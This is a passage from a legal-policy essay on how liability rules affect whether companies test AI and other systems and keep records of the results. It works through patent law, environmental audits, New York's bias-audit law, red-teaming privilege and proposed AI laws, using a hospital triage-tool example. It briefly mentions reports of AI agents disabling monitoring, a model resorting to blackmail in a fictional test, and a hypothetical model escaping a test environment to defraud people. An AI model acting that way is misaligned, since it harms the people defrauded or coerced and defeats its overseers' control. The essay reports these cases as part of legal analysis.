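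This is some evidence that liability affects records more than testing. But it comes mainly from people whom companies hire to test their systems or respond to breaches, and they would see little of a company that decided to do neither. The researchers did not interview companies' own general counsel, who might have known about such decisions.

### Engineers told not to read patents

In patent law, lawyers have told people to avoid learning about patents. An American company that uses someone else's patented invention owes damages even if it has never heard of the patent. A court can triple those damages if the infringement was willful, and to show that, the patent owner normally has to prove that the company knew of the patent. Ignorance may therefore spare the company the additional damages, though not the basic ones. The hospital has a similar incentive under strict liability with punitive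 damages.

Lemley and Tangri criticized this arrangement in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003). Stanford Law School quotes their conclusion that, for a potential infringer, "ignorance is bliss". Lemley writes in *Ignoring Patents* (2007) that virtually everyone ignores patents in industries such as computing, where products combine many components, and that companies and lawyers tell engineers not to read patents.

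Survey results are more mixed. The law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers and described the results in IPWatchdog (2013). Nearly two-thirds had read patents, and only three seemed to be avoiding them out of concern about willful infringement. One reader objected that anyone who understood the rule would also know not to admit avoiding patents. In a later Ouellette survey, summarized by Stanford Law School, 37% of electronics and software researchers said they had been instructed not to read patents.

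The two results are compatible. Much of the work in nanotechnology was still basic research, and researchers doing such work have less reason to fear a patent suit than a phone maker does. An instruction also doesn't prove that engineers obeyed it, or that fear of triple damages was the only reason for it. A phone may use thousands of patented inventions, and checking them all would be slow and expensive. Lemley suggests that ignoring patents may keep the patent system from crushing innovation in such industries. A hospital with one tool to test can't justify skipping the test on those grounds.

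Lawyers who warn engineers not to read patents may also be giving outdated advice and exaggerating the danger. Sandrik (2021), in *An Empirical Study*, analysed American decisions on willful infringement from 2010 to 2020 and found that reading patents, searching for them or answering a warning letter did not by itself lead courts to increase damages. Judges never increased damages when they thought a willful infringer had acted in good faith, but they did so in 87.5% of cases in which the defendant had directly copied the patent owner. But Sandrik studied cases that courts resolved, and companies that knew of a patent may have paid more to settle.

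Refusing to review patents can also backfire. In 2019 Motiva accused the electronics maker HTC of having a policy of not reviewing other people's patents and of telling employees not to review them. Judge Rodney Gilstrap held that this allegation was enough for a claim of willful infringement to proceed on a theory of willful blindness, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness*. He ruled before any evidence was presented, but the ruling means that telling employees not to review patents can itself help the plaintiff.

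### Did protecting environmental audits produce more of them?

If fear of lawsuits stops companies from examining themselves, reducing that fear should lead to more examinations. American states have tried this with environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its plants comply with pollution rules. Oregon passed the first law protecting such audits in 1993, and more than twenty states followed. Some states grant a privilege, which keeps the audit report out of court. Others grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects, and some grant both.

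In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than half of the companies that responded said they would expand their auditing in return for lower penalties. But when the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998, it found no appreciable difference in auditing between states with audit protection laws and states without them.

This suggests that something other than fear of penalties held most companies back, although there are other explanations. Many of the laws were only a few years old. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could still enforce federal rules in states that granted immunity, so companies were not fully protected. A company with plants in ten states may also have had one auditing policy for all of them.

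Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied manufacturing plants in Michigan, which grants both privilege and immunity. Even with this legal protection, plants with poor compliance records, which probably had the most violations to find, were less likely to conduct audits. Auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules. Because the study covers only one state, it can't show whether Michigan's law changed anything.

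Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what companies disclosed under a federal policy that reduces penalties for violations they find and correct themselves. Most of the disclosed violations were minor compared with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement, and they more often concerned reporting than emissions. The companies may have found few serious violations, or they may have found some and fixed them without disclosing them.

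### Missing audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, makes some AI audits compulsory. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. There are at least four possible reasons why the other 373 employers had posted no audit:

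- they used no such tool;
- they used one but decided that the law didn't cover it;
- they never had it audited; or
- they had it audited and kept the results to themselves.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, so Wright and colleagues do not treat a missing audit as proof of a violation.

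Nearly all the audits that employers published reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Either most tools pass this test, or employers with worse results tended not to publish them. Those employers would have had a reason to withhold their results, since the fine for a first violation is at most $500, while an audit showing a ratio of 0.5 could prompt a discrimination suit by thousands of applicants.

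In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Employers therefore had little to fear from breaking the law, which helps explain why they could skip the audits. This does not show whether they wanted to avoid knowing about bias, avoid publishing it or merely save the auditor's fee.

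### Meta's researchers and their lawyers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has faced some of the most direct allegations that a company cut back research for fear of the results. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after the leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that the claims were a few examples stitched together into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety. That number is evidence against a general ban on research, but it doesn't show whether lawyers blocked the most worrying studies.

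In a court filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta described a 2020 project called Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped the research and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would report feeling better without it. That criticism is reasonable, but it is also a reason to run a better study.

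If the allegations are right, Meta kept findings secret and stopped looking for more. It would still be unclear how much of this was due to fear of liability. Haugen's leak caused a public scandal and congressional hearings, which might have made Meta's managers wary of such research even if nobody could sue.

### Red teaming through a law firm

Lawyers now recommend for AI some of the methods that they use in breach investigations. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, warn that red teaming leaves a paper trail that opponents could use to prove that a company knew of a flaw. They advise companies to

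- have an outside law firm conduct or direct the tests for legal risks;
- keep those tests separate from ordinary performance testing, with different testers;
- show the results only to employees who need them; and
- tell regulators and the public as little as possible about them.

After a data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations and kept the one for its lawyers privileged. Some propose this as a model for AI red teaming, but they caution that no court has yet ruled on whether privilege applies there.

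If the hospital followed this advice, its IT department would measure how the triage tool affected waiting times, while a law firm counted missed emergencies. The count would go to the general counsel and a few managers. Nurses might never hear of it, though they could have watched for the kinds of patients the tool tends to miss.

Yet the managers could not use the privilege to deny what they had learned. It protects the report but not the facts in it, so a family's lawyer could still ask a manager under oath how often the tool fails. The hospital would also have trouble using the report in its own defence, because a company that reveals the favourable parts of a privileged report risks having to reveal the rest. A defendant that wants to cite its testing, as OpenAI did against the Raines, may therefore have to choose between keeping the report secret and using it to show that it took care.

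Eichen and colleagues call red teaming essential, and privilege may make a nervous company more willing to do it. Their advice creates work for law firms like theirs, and their article shows what some lawyers recommend, not how many companies follow that advice.

Other companies have relied on deletion. Evidence in American antitrust cases showed that Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default and had trained staff to "communicate with care". In 2023, the judge in one of those cases, brought by the game company Epic, told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The cases concerned competition rather than safety, but they show that missing documents can also count against a defendant.

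Lawyers worry about documents because a single one can decide a case. Some people concerned about AI risks want employees to use this by putting their warnings in writing. A manager can claim not to remember a conversation, but an email records what an employee warned of and when, which makes it riskier for the company to do nothing.

Suppose a nurse emails the hospital's managers details of several misses, and this raises the chance of the bad case from 5% to 20%. On average, testing, followed by human review if the result is bad, now costs $800,000 and prevents $3.6 million of harm. Testing therefore saves the hospital money if the chance of having to pay for that harm is above about 22%, compared with 39% before the email. The email also makes the hospital more likely to have to pay, because it proves that someone warned the managers.

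The nurse could testify about a spoken warning too, so the email adds most when managers would dispute what she said. Emailing warnings could also lead companies to discourage written ones even more strongly. If employees email every passing worry, managers will learn little from each message, but a plaintiff's lawyer may still find one that looks terrible in hindsight. The case for written warnings rests on reasoning about incentives and a few memorable lawsuits. Comparing companies that did and did not receive such emails would provide better evidence.

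### Damaging findings that AI companies published

AI companies have published a good deal that plaintiffs can use. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. A year later, when LASST's suit was already pending, OpenAI published a report on agents disabling monitoring, which California's attorney general later cited.

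These disclosures are strong evidence that the threat of liability does not stop leading AI companies from testing their systems or writing down the results. Their researchers want to publish, and the companies want governments and customers to trust them. They may also expect some findings to become public anyway. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face intrusion secret for long, because Hugging Face was the victim.

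These disclosures are weaker evidence that the companies publish everything important. OpenAI released the suicide figures along with test results showing that a newer model handled such conversations better, and a company may be less willing to publish a problem that it hasn't begun to fix. Some findings also carry less legal risk than others. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario, but there was no real victim who could sue. A company can also publish some findings and withhold others, which is roughly what California says OpenAI did when it answered the state's subpoenas.

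The disclosures are also weak evidence of how ordinary deployers would behave. A hospital has no large team of AI researchers who want to publish, and few outsiders expect it to report how its software performs. The New York employers, nearly all of whom posted no audit, are probably a better guide to what a hospital would disclose.

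## Rules meant to keep evaluations worth running

In the hospital calculation, testing the triage tool and adding human review after a bad result costs $350,000 on average. If families can prove one time in five that the hospital breached its duty to test, a hospital that doesn't test expects to pay $180,000. It saves $170,000 by not testing, while its patients suffer $900,000 more in expected harm. A rule meant to encourage testing has to close that $170,000 gap by making it cheaper to test or more expensive not to. Some rules do this in ways that leave the people the tool injures worse off.

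### Making the untested defendant prove its case

Chemical manufacturers faced a similar choice long before AI deployers did. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A cancer patient who sues a manufacturer must produce research showing that its product can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but the results might give plaintiffs the evidence they lack. Wagner concludes that choosing ignorance is rational for manufacturers.

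She thinks courts have confused two kinds of uncertainty. No experiment can settle some questions, such as exactly how a result in mice carries over to people. Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for an ordinary laboratory test. She would make manufacturers responsible for the ordinary tests, with three possible outcomes in court:

- If a manufacturer skipped minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, the court would presume that its product caused the harm. The victim would have to show only a normal or foreseeable exposure and a serious illness that the product might have caused.
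- If it did the minimal testing, the victim would have to prove causation as she does now.
- If it did state-of-the-art testing, published the results and found a low risk, it would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful.

For the triage tool, the equivalent presumption would be that an evaluation would have led the hospital to add human review in time to save the patient. This seems to achieve little, because most families never sue. The one-in-five figure assumed that four in five of those who do sue would win. If all of them won, the figure would rise only to 25%, and the hospital would run the evaluation only if it were above 39%.

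But the presumption also changes what happens after a suit. To rebut it, the hospital must show that it is in the probable case, which requires running the evaluation it skipped. Skipping the evaluation at the start now costs the hospital $425,000, which is $200,000 for the late evaluation plus 25% of $900,000. Testing at the start costs only $350,000, so the hospital tests. The threshold falls from 39% to about 17%, and victims are better off.

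The rule is harsh on small deployers. For the clinic with 2,000 patients, a $200,000 evaluation could prevent only $18,000 of harm a year. Skipping it would be sensible, yet a court would then presume against the clinic. Wagner would let manufacturers pool their research or buy it from one another, and clinics that use the same tool could do the same.

Much also depends on who defines minimal testing. If 1,000 old records were enough, a hospital in the bad case would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses. Ideally, Wagner would have a scientific panel set the requirements. She also concedes that a manufacturer with a worrying result from a minimal test would have little legal reason to investigate further, because victims would again bear the burden of proof.

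Wagner's later paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that victims should be able to make large companies investigate harms they have deliberately left unstudied. It builds on the "knowledge remedy" proposed by another law professor, Alexandra Lahav. If someone sued, a court could, for example, order the hospital to evaluate its tool. That would help if the managers had already used the tool for a year and feared that testing it would strengthen claims arising from that year, because the court would make that decision for them.

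### Missing records

Some judges have held missing evidence against defendants without waiting for a new rule. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had notified the hotel of the violation three times. Nobody knew how the drownings had happened. The California Supreme Court still ruled for the family, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. In *Elam v. Alcolac, Inc.* (1988), a Missouri chemical plant had failed to monitor and record its toxic releases as regulators required, so its neighbours couldn't prove what they had breathed in. The court excused the gaps in their evidence because the plant had caused them. Critics called the decision irrational, but Wagner suggests the judges understood the science well enough and were refusing to let the plant benefit from its missing records.

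Both defendants had broken specific safety rules. The usual American rule on lost electronic records is narrower. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party that should have preserved it meant to keep it from the other side. A hospital therefore runs a serious risk of that instruction if it deletes its logs after a complaint, but not if it never switched logging on. On its own, the rule makes it safer never to create records, so it works better alongside a duty to keep them, such as the AI Act's requirement to retain logs for six months.

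### Testing and reporting required by law

A regulator can fine a deployer even if no victim discovers what happened. The expected fine for not testing must exceed $170,000 to close the hospital's gap. A $1 million fine would be enough if the hospital had more than a 17% chance of being caught. New York's $500 fine for a first violation of its bias-audit law would not be enough even if the city caught every employer.

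California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

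SB 53 lets developers decide which tests their frameworks include, so a developer can still avoid a test whose result it would not want to publish. Polinsky and Shavell identified this weakness in mandatory disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require transparency reports and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The government would also license independent organisations to examine very large developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says these organisations would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could no longer comply just by following a weak plan of its own.

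The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its sponsors want a uniform national standard, so it might displace parts of SB 53.

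Neither SB 53 nor the bill would require the hospital to test anything, because both are aimed at developers of the largest models. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that earlier thresholds would have missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which were among the most capable. The text from Rep. Trahan's office partly addresses this by counting the computing power that developers use for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

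*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside evaluators. It proposes that auditors see confidential information, interview staff and examine internal deployment as well as public products. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the system had changed enough to undermine them. A company with such an auditor can't easily choose only the tests it expects to pass, or ask for a spoken briefing instead of a report. But it may choose and pay the auditor, and it may sue if a critical report lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, so they would protect good-faith audits from lawsuits, provided that the auditor or the developer is still liable for any harm.

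In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose a different protection, in which AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The company would still be liable to victims. If anything, a published finding makes it harder for the company to say that it could not have known about the problem. But the promise would do little for the hospital's patients, because outsiders can't test the tool on the hospital's own records.

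### Keeping the results out of court

A privilege for self-evaluation would make a test report less likely to become evidence. That matters if the duty to test is well enforced, because testing then stops being worthwhile once the report adds more than $550,000 to the hospital's expected liability. The privilege would not reduce the $170,000 gap, which exists even if nobody can use the report. This may be one reason surveys found no more environmental auditing in states that protected audits than in states that did not.

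American courts have mostly been unwilling to create such a privilege. In an early exception, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of its staff's review of a patient's death from the patient's estate, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another candidly if their words could become evidence. But in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for universities' peer reviews of professors. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises*, the Ninth Circuit held that a shipping company could not withhold its safety committee's minutes from an injured seaman. The judges thought companies would hold routine safety reviews anyway, partly to avoid lawsuits. That assumption is reasonable where victims can trace their injuries, as a seaman usually can, but much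 less so where a patient never learns that the advice to wait came from software.

Congress has given hospitals more protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for, and reports to, a registered patient safety organisation. A hospital might be able to evaluate its triage tool under this scheme. The Act does not protect the underlying medical records, so a family's expert could still use them to repeat the evaluation.

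A privilege can do victims great harm if it covers a hospital that reads a bad result and does nothing. Such a hospital would owe $20 million if every family could prove its claim, while human review costs $3 million. If secrecy cut the families' chance of success below 15%, ignoring the result would be cheaper. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) lists state privilege laws among the rules that help polluters conceal information. A privilege that lapsed unless the deployer acted on what it found would avoid the worst of this problem.

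Schwarcz and colleagues, who found in interviews that lawyers kept breach reports from being written down, propose a privilege for incident response that a company cannot waive. Ordinarily, a company that shows a privileged report to too many people may lose the protection. Under the proposal, it could share the report with its engineers, insurer and regulator without that risk, and its lawyers would have less reason to insist on spoken briefings. The privilege would help the hospital after a patient had died, but it would not cover an evaluation before launch.

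If the hospital adds human review after a death, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already bars the family from using that change to prove that the hospital was negligent or the tool defective. The family may use the change for other purposes, such as showing that review was feasible if the hospital denies it. But many courts apply the rule only to the change itself, not to the investigation that led to it.

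That limit matters to a hospital that has already run the tool for a year. In the earlier example, testing would save the hospital $190,000 in the coming year, but a bad result would add $270,000 to what it expected to pay last year's families. If Rule 407 covered such an evaluation, the hospital would test. Last year's families would be no worse off, because without the protection the hospital would not have tested and they would never have had the result. The families who would lose compensation are those at hospitals that would have tested anyway.

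### Immunity in return for certification

Ball would instead reward developers that volunteer for safety audits. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that passed would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, but would lose this immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the government could revoke that body's licence, and all its clients would then lose their immunity.

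Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose providers are mostly not liable for what criminals do with them. He also argues that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases. But he wrote in 2025 that OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped a test environment and defrauded people.

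The hospital's missed emergencies are not misuse, so Ball's scheme would not cover them. But suppose a state offered certified hospitals immunity from negligence claims over AI. A strict certifier would require the local evaluation, with review after a bad result, which costs $350,000. A hospital that expects to pay only $180,000 in damages would decline. A lax certifier might charge $50,000 and accept the vendor's own test results. The hospital would then save $130,000 without testing, and the families would lose $180,000 in expected compensation. The threat of losing its licence would deter the certifier only if somebody noticed the missed emergencies.

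Brundage and colleagues, who list Ball among their contributors, share the worry. They think the case for a liability shield is strongest for deliberate misuse that even best practice could not have prevented. They also think a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A defence of reasonable precautions, like the one in Slabe's proposed offence, is a safer reward than a broad shield because a court checks what the company did.

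### What insurers want

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, so companies hide findings that could prevent later accidents. Several contributors work for insurers, which would benefit from better data, but the cybersecurity interviews support this claim.

Trout and colleagues would like legislators to make clearer who is liable. Uncertainty can weaken the incentive to test even if victims are sure to recover from somebody. If the hospital expects the vendor to pay half of any damages, it tests only if the chance of liability exceeds 78%, twice the usual threshold. The vendor may likewise be counting on the hospital to pay half. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability. Trout and colleagues oppose replacing liability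 with blanket immunity for certified companies, since insurers would then have much less reason to check how those companies behave.

They also want companies to disclose severe incidents and the government to run a database for voluntary, anonymous reports of other problems. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots report mistakes and near misses and NASA removes the names. Like a nurse's email, reports from similar hospitals could make testing worthwhile by raising the managers' estimate of the chance of the bad case. A family could not learn from an anonymous report which hospital had the problem, but would lose nothing as long as hospitals could not use the database to hide their own records from a court. Insurers could also refuse to settle a major claim without a structured report on what went wrong, which would give lawyers a reason to have one written.

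### Rules that fit together and rules that conflict

If families can prove a breach one time in five, as before, and a written test result adds $200,000 to the hospital's expected liability, neither a privilege nor Wagner's presumption is enough by itself to keep the test worth running.

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Does the hospital test? |
|---|---|---|---|
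| No change | $180,000 | $550,000 | No |
| Privilege for test results | $180,000 | $350,000 | No |
| Presumption against untested hospitals | $425,000 | $550,000 | No |
| Both | $425,000 | $350,000 | Yes |

The combination works only if the privilege is narrow. A hospital that wants to escape the presumption must prove that it ran an adequate test, and families can't challenge that claim if the report is secret. A better rule would let families read the report and use it to seek compensation, but not punitive damages from a hospital that acted on the result. The hospital would then have less to fear from keeping an honest record.

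A legal duty to test works well with limits on how plaintiffs can use the results, because a deployer protected by those limits still has to run the tests. Clear liability works well with insurance, since an insurer that expects to pay for missed emergencies has a reason to ask how many there are.

A broad privilege conflicts with adverse inferences, because a jury can't fairly hold a missing report against a hospital that was entitled to withhold it. Certification that brings immunity conflicts with most of the other rules, because a presumption against untested hospitals has no effect on a hospital that nobody can sue, and its insurer has no claims to factor into premiums. Mandatory publication can discourage voluntary testing, so a legislature that wants to publish hospitals' miss rates would also have to require hospitals to measure them.
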